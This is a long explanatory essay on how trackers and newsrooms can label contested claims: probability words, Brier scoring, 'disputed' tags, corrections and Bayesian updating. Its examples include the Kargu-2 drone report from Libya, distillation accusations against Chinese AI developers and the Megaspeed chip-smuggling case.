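A UN panel's 2021 report on Libya described attacks a year earlier on retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted the fighters down. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that explodes on its target. The panel added that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. In late May 2021, news outlets began reporting that a drone might have killed people on its own for the first time, and some stated this as fact.

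The headline is true only if the Kargu-2 was in Libya, soldiers used it in this attack, it chose its target without an operator, somebody died, and no such weapon had killed anyone before. The panel was firm that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. The panel's "or" leaves open whether soldiers used it in this attack, because the sentence would be true even if ordinary drones had done all the hunting. The remark about connectivity describes what the weapon could do, not which mode anyone selected. The panel reported heavy losses among the fighters but did not attribute a death to a Kargu-2 acting alone.

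The manufacturer's chief executive denied the third part, saying the drone could not attack a person unless an operator pushed a button. The company had an interest in saying so, but outsiders with access to the drone could test the statement.

Whether the Kargu-2 was the first depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Israel's Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and dives on them without further orders, was in service decades earlier. A writer who counts the Harpy would need to know that none ever killed a radar crew to call the Kargu-2 the first. If each of the last four parts had a 70 per cent probability given the parts before it, which is generous for some, the headline would be 24 per cent likely.

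### The cost of splitting

Splitting a claim into parts makes its entry longer, and people read only some of what is on a page. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen estimated in 2008, from the browsing records of a small group, that visitors spend about 4.4 more seconds on a web page for every 100 words added, which is enough time to read about 18 of them. The data are old and the readers weren't consulting a tracker, but if an editor turns one line into six, many people will probably read only the first.

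Splitting a claim into parts has other drawbacks. Someone has to keep each part up to date. The editor's choice of parts can also bias the result, because a charge split into ten parts, eight of them unproven, looks weaker than the same charge split into three. An accused company can then point to the weakest part and say that the tracker has not confirmed the charge.

Merging the parts also lets the accuser present the weaker ones as if they were as certain as the strongest. That could have serious consequences, because a House bill would require the government to publish a list of entities responsible for extracting American models and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A company listed for a few thousand exchanges would have the same label as one that had collected millions.

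A tracker doesn't need every possible part. Parts belong together if they stand or fall together, as the identity of the company and the breach of Anthropic's terms nearly do. They need separate labels if different people vouch for them, if their likelihoods differ by a band or more, or if a denial answers only one of them. By that test the six parts of the distillation charge shrink to four:

> As of 5 December 2026, Chinese developers have almost certainly trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, because their own papers describe it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax very likely collected Claude's outputs against Anthropic's terms. Confidence in this is moderate, because Anthropic holds the records and competes with all three. American agencies also name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and say the Chinese government "likely" knew, but have published no direct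 evidence that it did. Nobody has measured how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress. China's ministries call the accusation groundless and distillation common, and have not answered the claims about particular companies.

The entry is about a hundred words long and is ordered so that a reader who stops after the first sentence has learned something true and well supported. The political dispute is mostly about the later sentences. An editor with room for only one line should print the first sentence and link to the rest. Printing only the word "disputed" would suggest that the dispute extends to the one part that the developers themselves have documented.

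## What readers make of labels and corrections

Telling readers that DeepSeek "very likely" collected Claude's outputs is useful only if they take "very likely" to mean roughly what the editor meant. A tag such as "disputed" could also change how readers see the stories around it, and readers might still believe a story after it has been corrected. Psychologists have run experiments on all three problems, but seldom with claims as unsettled as those about smuggled chips or secret raids.

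### Do readers understand "very likely"?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, ties words to probabilities much as ICD 203 does. "Very likely" means more than 90 per cent and "very unlikely" means less than 10 per cent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. Some participants saw only the words, some could also open the panel's conversion table, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each word.

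When the sentences had no numbers, 53 per cent of the best estimates fell outside the official range, compared with 41 per cent when they did. Most errors were towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33 per cent without numbers and 17 per cent with them. Budescu and his co-authors call this an "illusion of communication", because people assume that everyone else understands the words as they do.

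Budescu, Por and colleagues later ran a similar test in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that more than 10,000 people took part. Numbers in brackets helped again. According to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), members of the public took "very unlikely" to mean a 41 per cent chance on average.

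The IPCC's scale may be part of the problem. Its "likely" covers everything above 66 per cent and so includes "very likely", which few readers would guess. The ICD 203 bands don't overlap in this way. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested them in *Verbal probabilities* on 924 members of the public, more than half of them Australian. The participants read eight sentences from published American intelligence reports and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability each author meant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats.

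| Where readers could find the official range | Average overlap with that range | Best estimates inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a note that appeared under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The researchers calculated overlap by dividing the part that two ranges share by the whole span they cover. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent, when the official range is 5 to 20, shares 10 points out of 19 and scores 53 per cent. The measure penalises narrow ranges, even those inside the official one. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 70 per cent, when the official range is 55 to 80, scores only 40 per cent. When other researchers rescored the answers without this penalty, agreement rose in every format and brackets still helped as much. The last column of the table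 doesn't have this problem and shows the same pattern.

The linked table did little good because few people used it. Fewer than half of those who had the link clicked on it, and those who did looked up about two of the eight sentences. In one of the climate experiments, participants consulted the table one time in eight.

Psychologists have also tested NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60 to 90 per cent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40. About 1,200 Canadians and Americans each read one forecast about civilians in an invented crisis, expressed as a word, a numerical range or both. Of those who saw only the word, 40 per cent gave a best estimate inside the official range, compared with 69 per cent of those who saw the numbers, with or without the word. Nearly a quarter of the people who saw only a word answered exactly 50 per cent, perhaps because they could not turn the word into a number.

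*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies of how people put numbers on words for probability, gives an average of 84 per cent for "very likely", which is inside the ICD 203 band. But answers varied widely around that average, so an editor can't assume that each reader will understand the phrase that way.

Readers interpret negative probability words less consistently than positive ones. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, readers' best estimates varied much more for "unlikely" (a standard deviation of about 21 points) than for "likely" (13 points). *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) criticises the IPCC's recommendation to use negative terms such as "unlikely" for improbable outcomes. An editor can avoid the problem by replacing "unlikely" with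 a numerical range, as in "there is a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the reseller shipped the chips to China".

These results support intelligence analysts' practice of stating a likelihood, but not the way they usually print it. American and British agencies define their terms in a table, which someone reading a single sentence from a report may never see. A tracker that copies the scale should write "very likely (80–95 per cent)" every time. The Admiralty code is harder to understand without its key, because "F3" contains no ordinary word. Kelly and colleagues found that even people who saw the code's definitions seem to have averaged the letter and the number.

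### How much accuracy do broad bands lose?

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 per cent. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and ask how much information is lost by using such words, even when the reader understands them.

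The researchers used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 per cent scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. The researchers then rounded every forecast to the middle of a band and scored it again. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

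| Forecasters | Seven ICD 203 bands | Three equal bands | Two equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Individuals without training | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Groups with training | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| "Superforecasters", the top 2 per cent each year | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The figures for superforecasters are huge partly because their original scores on a few questions were close to zero. Their median losses were 1.7, 54.7 and 141.7 per cent.

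Ordinary forecasters therefore lose almost no accuracy when their estimates are sorted into seven bands. When an agency gives only a confidence level and readers treat it as a likelihood, they get three bands. Friedman and colleagues point to the American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, which included a list of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments. Those judgments said instead that the CIA and FBI had "high confidence", and the National Security Agency "moderate confidence", that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump. A phrase such as "we assess" leaves two bands, because it tells the reader only that the writer thinks the statement is more likely true than false.

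The label "unproven" doesn't separate likely claims from unlikely ones. If readers take it to mean even odds, every claim with that label gets a Brier score of 0.25, whether it proves true or false. The forecasters averaged 0.153, and lower scores are better. Their questions were different from a fact-checker's, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much readers could gain if "unproven" came with a likelihood.

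Misunderstanding a probability word causes much larger errors than rounding. Suppose an analyst gives 10 per cent to each of many claims, and one in ten of them proves true. The average Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If the analyst rounds to 12.5 per cent, the middle of the ICD 203 band for "very unlikely", the score rises to about 0.0906, which is 0.7 per cent worse. If the analyst prints only the words and readers take them to mean 41 per cent, as the public did with the IPCC's "very unlikely", the readers' score is about 0.186, roughly twice as bad. For an editor with limited time, printing the band beside the word is therefore more useful than working out whether the true figure is 12 or 15 per cent.

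All the forecasts were about the future, which is an important limit when applying the data to claims about a past raid or shipment. Friedman and colleagues expect people to find past and present facts easier to judge than future ones, which would make precision more useful for such facts, but they had no data to test this. Their forecasters also answered questions that could be settled, usually within months. An editor who labels claims about secret operations may never learn the answers and so has much less chance to improve.

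### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Editors may accept all this and still hesitate to publish a range, because it could make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this concern. In one, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only the figure, a second also saw a numerical range, and a third also saw a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

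On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.52 when it stood alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The drop with the range was small enough to be due to chance. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with the range and fell slightly with the vague sentence. One experiment used migration figures, a subject that divides the British public. People hostile to immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty as everyone else did.

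The researchers then showed 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website one of three versions of an article on unemployment. One version gave the rate as "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers of that version saw the figure as less certain, but trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as other readers did.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with a COVID-19 statistic and 10,519 people in 12 countries. Giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, and a vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. These drops were small, and admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in either of their two studies.

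In these experiments, adding only "estimated" or "around" to a figure did not make readers more uncertain about it. The experiments did not test "reportedly", but if it works the same way, many readers will not notice it. The sentence that reduced trust the most expressed doubt without indicating how much. Newsrooms do something similar when they write that they "could not independently verify" a report. Lower trust may be right for a thinly sourced claim, but readers cannot tell from such a sentence whether the doubt is small or large.

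The experiments provide less evidence about confidence levels. Kerr and colleagues distinguish *direct* uncertainty, which is about the number itself, from *indirect* uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it. Every experiment here tested direct uncertainty, but a confidence level expresses the indirect kind, so the experiments don't show whether readers would trust an editor less for writing "confidence in this judgment is low." The experiments also used quantities from official or scientific sources, whereas the claim that the military used Claude in the Maduro raid is either true or false.

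Using numbers instead of words can also help or hurt a forecaster's credibility after the event. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) looked at forecasters who had given an event a low probability. Those who had used numbers kept more credibility than those who had used words if the event happened, and less if it didn't. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

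Someone who wants to persuade has a reason to prefer words to numbers. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which people gave estimates to others and strategically used vaguer language when they had an incentive to persuade. A speaker who thinks a claim is 57 per cent likely can call it "probable" and leave the audience to imagine a higher figure, without saying anything false. The experiments don't show that the American agencies had such a motive when they wrote that Chinese officials were "likely" aware of distillation, but they do give a reporter a good reason to ask the accuser for a percentage.

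### What a "disputed" tag does to other stories

Most claims never get a label, so readers also have to interpret a missing one. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) showed people true and false headlines and put warnings on some of the false ones. The warnings modestly lowered belief in the headlines that carried them, but they also made false headlines without a warning seem more accurate than they did to people who saw no warnings at all. The researchers called this the "implied truth effect". In a passage quoted in the review *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, they explain that a missing warning could mean either that nobody has checked the headline or that someone has checked it and found it true.

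Readers can reasonably treat an untagged headline as more likely to be true if checkers tag many of the false ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all headlines are false, and that checkers tag 40 per cent of the false ones and none of the true ones. In every 100 headlines, 50 are true and 30 are false but untagged, so an untagged headline has a 62.5 per cent chance of being true (50 in 80), up from 50 per cent. But if checkers tag only 2 per cent of the false headlines, the chance is about 50.5 per cent, and a reader who still assumes 62.5 per cent has been misled. The more readers overestimate the share of false headlines that checkers tag, the larger their error.

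Other researchers have not always found the implied truth effect. Katherine Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared the tags "Disputed" and "Rated false" and found that neither changed belief in untagged headlines. Both lowered belief in the headlines that carried them, and "Rated false" lowered it more. Pennycook's team found that the effect disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as verified, so that a missing label no longer looked like approval.

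This matters most for fact-checkers, because their verdicts cover only a small, deliberately chosen part of what people read. A tracker has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it marks three of its forty entries on chip smuggling "disputed", readers may take the other thirty-seven as accepted. Labelling the thirty-seven "not yet assessed" would work like the 6 in the Admiralty code, which marks information whose truth cannot be judged.

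Readers can also take a descriptive label as a verdict. *Labeling AI-generated media online* tested labels on social media posts. In one experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, even though it describes only how a picture was made and a true post can carry such a picture. "False" lowered belief by 0.23 standard deviations, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Readers could similarly misread the labels used by courts and incident databases, which describe a stage or a type of source. A reader may take "alleged" as a hint that the editor doubts the claim, or "under investigation" as a hint of guilt, when the rule behind the label implies neither.

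A short explanation probably makes a label more effective. *The influence of fake news on face-trait learning* mentions an experiment in which a warning had more effect on perceived accuracy when it included a reason. It also cites work suggesting that a warning is more effective immediately after a false headline than beside it, because people forget a message's credibility sooner than its content. An entry could follow both suggestions by putting the claim first, then the label, then the reason.

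### Does a correction undo a first impression?

The *continued influence effect* is people's tendency to keep relying on information after they have learned that it was wrong. In the classic experiment, participants read 10 to 15 short messages about an invented warehouse fire, presented as a developing news story. An early message suggests that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and a later one says that there were none. The participants then answer questions such as what might have caused the explosions.

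*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* recounts that many people still mention flammable liquids, even when they remember the correction and even when researchers warned them in advance that misinformation tends to linger. To measure the effect, researchers compare three groups: people who read the false detail and no correction, people who read both, and people who never saw the false detail. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* reports that the corrected group usually relies on the detail less than the uncorrected group, but often more than the people who never saw it.

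The best overall estimate of how well corrections work comes from a meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020), who pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. They found that corrections, on average, did not quite remove the effect of the original message. The remaining effect was small, a correlation of about 0.05, where 0 means no leftover influence. Corrections worked less well when the original message came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. They worked better when the original source issued them.

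For a newspaper scoop, the average probably understates the problem, because a credible source, repetition and delay each weaken corrections. The *Wall Street Journal* is credible, other outlets repeated its story about Claude within hours, and a correction to a story about a classified operation would most likely come months or years later, if at all.

*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that people rated statements they had seen before as truer than new ones. Labels attributing the statements to advertising or scientific studies on first reading made no significant difference later. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, several exposures to false anti-vaccine headlines raised their accuracy rating from 2.18 to 2.56, although people's intention to get vaccinated did not change.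 This is a concern for journalists who rely on attribution, because a reader who meets the DeepSeek smuggling story five times may remember the smuggling and forget that it came from six unnamed people. The effect of repetition seems to vanish when people judge accuracy as they read, which is an argument for labels that prompt them to do so.

After a correction, accusations seem to keep more of their influence than praise does. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effect of positive and negative false claims equally, but negative claims had influenced attitudes more to begin with, so some of their effect survived. This matters for labels taken from court records, such as those in Linwei Ding's case. Even after an editor changes the label on his espionage charges to "acquitted", some people who read the January headlines will probably still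 think of him as a spy for China. The label "convicted" was accurate for seven months, so reporting the formal stages of a case can have this effect even when nobody makes a mistake.

Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* that how a writer arranges a correction matters little, so rewording one may not help much. Researchers have more recently begun tracking eye movements to see how people process a correction as they read it, as in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*.

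### When nobody knows the answer

In nearly all the experiments on tags and corrections, the researchers knew the truth because they had written the warehouse story or chosen headlines that fact-checkers had found false. They could therefore count any belief that persisted after a correction as an error. A later report that contradicts the claims about the Maduro raid or the smuggled Blackwell chips, however, might itself be wrong.

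Some leftover belief is reasonable when the correction itself may be wrong. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50 per cent likely, and a newspaper report raises that to 80 per cent. Another outlet then says that the newspaper's source was mistaken. If the outlet is right, the report is worthless as evidence and the probability should return to 50 per cent. But if the reader thinks there is only an 80 per cent chance that the outlet is right, the probability should be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56 per cent. A psychologist might count those six extra points as continued influence in a laboratory experiment, but for a contested claim they reflect ordinary caution about the correction.

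PolitiFact, for example, withdrew its rating of the claim that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory. Before it did, people in an experiment who still thought the claim possible would have looked as if they were resisting a correction.

The experiments also test abrupt reversals, from true to false. Intelligence analysts and graders more often move a claim by one step, such as from "roughly even chance" to "likely" or from a 3 to a 2. The experiments don't show whether readers notice such a step or remember only the first label. They also don't show what happens when a label goes up, as the label on DeepSeek's access to Blackwell chips should have in November 2026. Readers who saw "unproven" in 2025 may underrate the evidence now, just as others overrate a claim that an editor has withdrawn.

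The evidence gives journalists good reason to withhold a verdict at first, because an early "false" or "confirmed" is hard to take back. But a headline such as OODA Loop's on DeepSeek still leaves a first impression, however the text below it attributes the claim.

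## When a label should change

Many readers keep believing a claim after it has been corrected, so an editor who changes a label has to make the change hard to miss. The editor also has to decide which news justifies a change. The claim that Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, helped move restricted Nvidia chips to China is a useful example because the evidence came out in dated stages over fourteen months. Some of the most vivid evidence had no clear connection to Megaspeed.

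### Megaspeed from October 2025 to December 2026

In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia's chips, had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia replied that its staff had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no diversion.

In December 2025 Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported more Nvidia chips than Nvidia had seen on its visits. This evidence relied much less on unnamed sources, but it did not show that any of the chips were in China. Megaspeed might have stored the missing chips or kept them at a site nobody had visited.

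On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, according to the Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, had a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers as though for its own use. A shipping company then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for China. The conspirators allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, allegedly helped to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies with a hair dryer.

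The release names neither Megaspeed nor Super Micro, and it includes a footnote that "every fact described should be treated as an allegation". A reader who assumed that Company-1 was Megaspeed would have become much surer of the claim that day. But Super Micro has since said it began blocking Megaspeed from its business in February 2025. Prosecutors allege that the scheme sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China that April and May, and that Company-1 was still staging dummies for the manufacturer's auditors in August. If Super Micro's account is right, Company-1 was probably another firm.

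AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed and that Sun took part. It settles nothing about Liaw, and American judges generally don't let jurors treat one defendant's plea as proof of another's guilt. The plea also has no known bearing on Megaspeed.

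On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment, which did name Megaspeed. It adds a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, who allegedly financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the shipments to China. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche alleging that Shao used his own companies as a front to hide whom the orders were for.

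None of these accusations has gone to trial yet. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while prosecutors describe Chang and Shao as fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, Super Micro or Nvidia. Megaspeed did not immediately respond to Reuters, but said in November that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business". Super Micro blamed "three rogue individuals".

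An editor could easily overstate the new indictment. The alleged scheme involved servers worth more than $2.5 billion, but prosecutors don't attribute all of them to Megaspeed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) also omits "allegedly" where it states, beneath its headline, that the defendants "conspired". Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, uses "alleged" in the first sentence but not in the headline.

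### Four labels for the same claim

The table shows how each tradition might have labelled the claim that Megaspeed helped move restricted chips to China. The journalist's entries are sample wording.

| Date | Intelligence analyst | Military grader | Journalist | Editor with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unlikely, low confidence | F3 | "Officials are investigating whether…" | Under investigation |
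| December 2025 | Likely, low confidence | B2 | "Imports exceeded the chips Nvidia saw, Bloomberg found" | Under investigation |
| March 2026 | No change | No new grade | No change | No change; three men charged in a separate record |
| October 2026 | No change | No new grade | No change | No change; Sun's status becomes "pleaded guilty" |
| 8 December 2026 | Very likely, moderate confidence | B2 | "Prosecutors allege…" | Alleged in an indictment; company not charged |

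The labels differ most over Bloomberg's finding. The analyst moves from "unlikely" to "likely" mainly because of it, but the editor with fixed rules keeps the same label because no court or agency acted on it. A supplier deciding in January 2026 whether to sell to Megaspeed would have learned more from the analyst's label or the journalist's sentence than from the editor's label. The fixed rules protected Megaspeed from an editor's guess about shipping records, and they will be the easiest to defend if the accusation turns out to be unfounded.

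The grader gave the claim a B2 in both December 2025 and December 2026, although the evidence had changed considerably. The first grade covered trade data that fit an earlier newspaper story, and the second covered an indictment by prosecutors, who can compel evidence. A generous grader might give the indictment a 1, since Bloomberg's import records seem to have a separate origin. A strict grader would keep it at 2, because the prosecutors may have relied on the same records.

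The journalist's wording is correct at every stage, but readers can see that the case has grown stronger only if they notice the change from "investigating whether" to "allege". The Associated Press made the change explicit on 8 December. Its story, carried by Broadband Breakfast as *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), calls the indictment the Trump administration's "most definitive allegation to date" about Megaspeed. That wording is safer than Oreskovic's suggestion that law enforcement had officially linked the company to smuggling allegations for the first time, because the government had confirmed in November that it was investigating Megaspeed over possible export violations.

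### The update in numbers

The analyst sets the labels by applying Bayes' rule to invented figures. The starting odds are 1 to 3 that a large buyer of this kind is helping to move chips to China. The newspaper's report and Nvidia's reply, taken together, are twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. That ratio is three for a gap between imports and the chips Nvidia saw, and five for an indictment that names the company.

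| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 3 | 25% | Unlikely |
| *New York Times* report and Nvidia's reply | 2 | 2 to 3 | 40% | Unlikely |
| Bloomberg's import figures | 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% | Likely |
| Super Micro charges and Sun's plea | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | Likely |
| Indictment naming Megaspeed | 5 | 10 to 1 | 91% | Very likely |

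Multiplying by both the 2 and the 5 may count some evidence twice. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that Commerce had opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and that the Justice Department later took the lead on the criminal side. The newspaper reported on the Commerce investigation in October 2025, and the indictment probably grew out of that same investigation. If all the evidence in the report is also behind the indictment, the analyst should drop the 2. The odds are then 1/3 × 3 × 5 = 5, a probability of 83 per cent.

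The label is "very likely" whether the report and the indictment overlap completely (83 per cent) or not at all (91 per cent), so the analyst does not need to know exactly how much they overlap. Counting the report in 2025 was not a mistake, because there was no indictment then for it to overlap with.

The starting odds matter more. A sceptic who began at odds of 1 to 9, or 10 per cent, would reach 77 per cent with all three ratios and about 63 per cent without the ratio of 2. Both figures are only "likely", so the entry should show its starting odds.

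New information can also change the weight of old evidence. According to *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026), Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's compliance staff inspect certain boxes during a visit, so Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Huang dated this to July 2025, while the two departments say June. Either way, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed months before it told reporters that its visits had found no diversion.

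Suppose the analyst gave the newspaper's report a ratio of 4, then halved it to account for the reply, because Nvidia's inspectors seemed to have an even chance of noticing missing chips. After Huang's testimony, the analyst might cut that chance to 10 per cent. The reply would then multiply the odds by 0.9 instead of 0.5, raising the combined ratio from 2 to 3.6 and the estimate for December 2025 from 67 to 78 per cent. An honest editor would add the new estimate in a note dated December 2026 and leave the old label unchanged.

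### How much evidence justifies a new label

An analyst may revise a probability after every article, but readers would tire of a published label that changed as often. One workable rule is to change the label when the estimate crosses into another band, when the formal status changes, or when a source withdraws the evidence behind the claim. Under this rule, an article that only repeats known evidence doesn't change the label.

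The rule could switch a label repeatedly near the edge of a band, each time an estimate drifts from 79 to 81 per cent or back. An editor can avoid this by changing the label only when the estimate is, say, three points past the boundary. If the label comes with a percentage, the editor can still update the percentage in small steps.

Changing a label in small steps seems to be good practice. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied forecasters in a long-running tournament on world politics and found that those who revised their estimates often, and by small amounts, were more accurate than those who made rare, large revisions. The result doesn't prove that frequent revision causes accuracy, since careful people may both revise often and forecast well. The forecasters also had public news to respond to, whereas there may be no news about a secret shipment for a year.

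### Scoring past labels with the Brier score

A record of old labels lets an editor find out how good they were. One way is the Brier score, the squared error that Friedman and colleagues used to rate forecasts, on which lower is better. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. (Brier's original version added up the squared differences for every possible outcome, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no claim, so an editor who compares published scores should check which version they use.)

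The score rewards honesty. If an editor believes that a claim has probability *p* but publishes *x*, the editor's expected score is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*²

The slope of this expression with respect to *x* is 2(*x* − *p*), which is zero only when *x* equals *p*. The editor therefore gets the best score on average by publishing the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks a claim is 67 per cent likely but writes 90 to sound decisive should expect a worse score.

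A label's score should also reflect how long readers saw it. Forecasting tournaments do this by averaging the score over the days on which a question is open. Suppose the Megaspeed claim eventually proves true. The analyst's 40 per cent scores 0.36 and stood for about two months, and the 67 per cent scores 0.11 and stood for about twelve, so the average is 0.15. If the editor had taken six months to react to Bloomberg's finding, the average would have been 0.25, no better than writing "50 per cent" throughout. If the claim proves false, an editor who reacted promptly averages 0.40, much worse than writing "50 per cent" throughout.

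One claim is weak evidence of an editor's skill, because a sensible estimate can turn out wrong. Across many claims, the score can be split into parts that show what to fix. For example, a tracker with 40 settled claims might have given 20 of them a 30 per cent probability, of which 8 proved true, and the other 20 an 80 per cent probability, of which 14 proved true. In total, 22 of the 40 claims, or 55 per cent, were true.

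| Part of the score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty: how hard the claims were | 0.55 × 0.45 | 0.2475 |
| Resolution: how well the labels separated true claims from false | Average of (0.40 − 0.55)² and (0.70 − 0.55)² | 0.0225 |
| Calibration error: how far the stated figures were from the real frequencies | Average of (0.30 − 0.40)² and (0.80 − 0.70)² | 0.0100 |
| Brier score | 0.2475 − 0.0225 + 0.0100 | 0.2350 |

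This tracker was overconfident at both ends. If it had used 40 and 70 per cent, its score would have been 0.225. That correction is easy, but the low resolution is a more serious problem because the labels hardly separated true claims from false ones. Only better evidence or better judgment can improve that.

An editor can't score "alleged" or B2 this way, but can still count how often claims with each label proved true. That count may be more useful than the label's definition. Readers would want to know, for example, if 70 per cent of a tracker's "alleged" claims later proved true.

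A score based only on settled claims may overstate or understate the editor's accuracy, because claims that reach a courtroom differ from those that nobody pursues. The editor also has to decide in advance what would settle a claim. A jury could convict Liaw without deciding what Megaspeed did, and the two defendants who could say more about the alleged shipments may never stand trial.

### How often newsrooms correct mistakes

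A news story that was never corrected may still contain errors. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, asked people who appeared in newspaper stories to check them. In his 2005 study of 14 American newspapers, they reported at least one mistake in 61 per cent of local news and feature stories. In 2007 Maier reported that ten newspapers had left uncorrected about 98 per cent of the 1,220 stories in which sources found factual errors.

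Some of the sources may have been wrong about the errors, and many of the errors were small. Often the newspaper didn't know about an error because few sources asked for a correction. Errors in contested claims about smuggling or secret raids may also go uncorrected, because anyone able to spot them may have a strong reason to keep quiet.

Maier's figure also implies that a missing correction is weak evidence that a story is sound. If newspapers leave 98 per cent of flawed stories uncorrected and never correct a sound one, the absence of a correction multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.98, which lowers a 50 per cent chance to 49.5 per cent.

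### What correction policies cover

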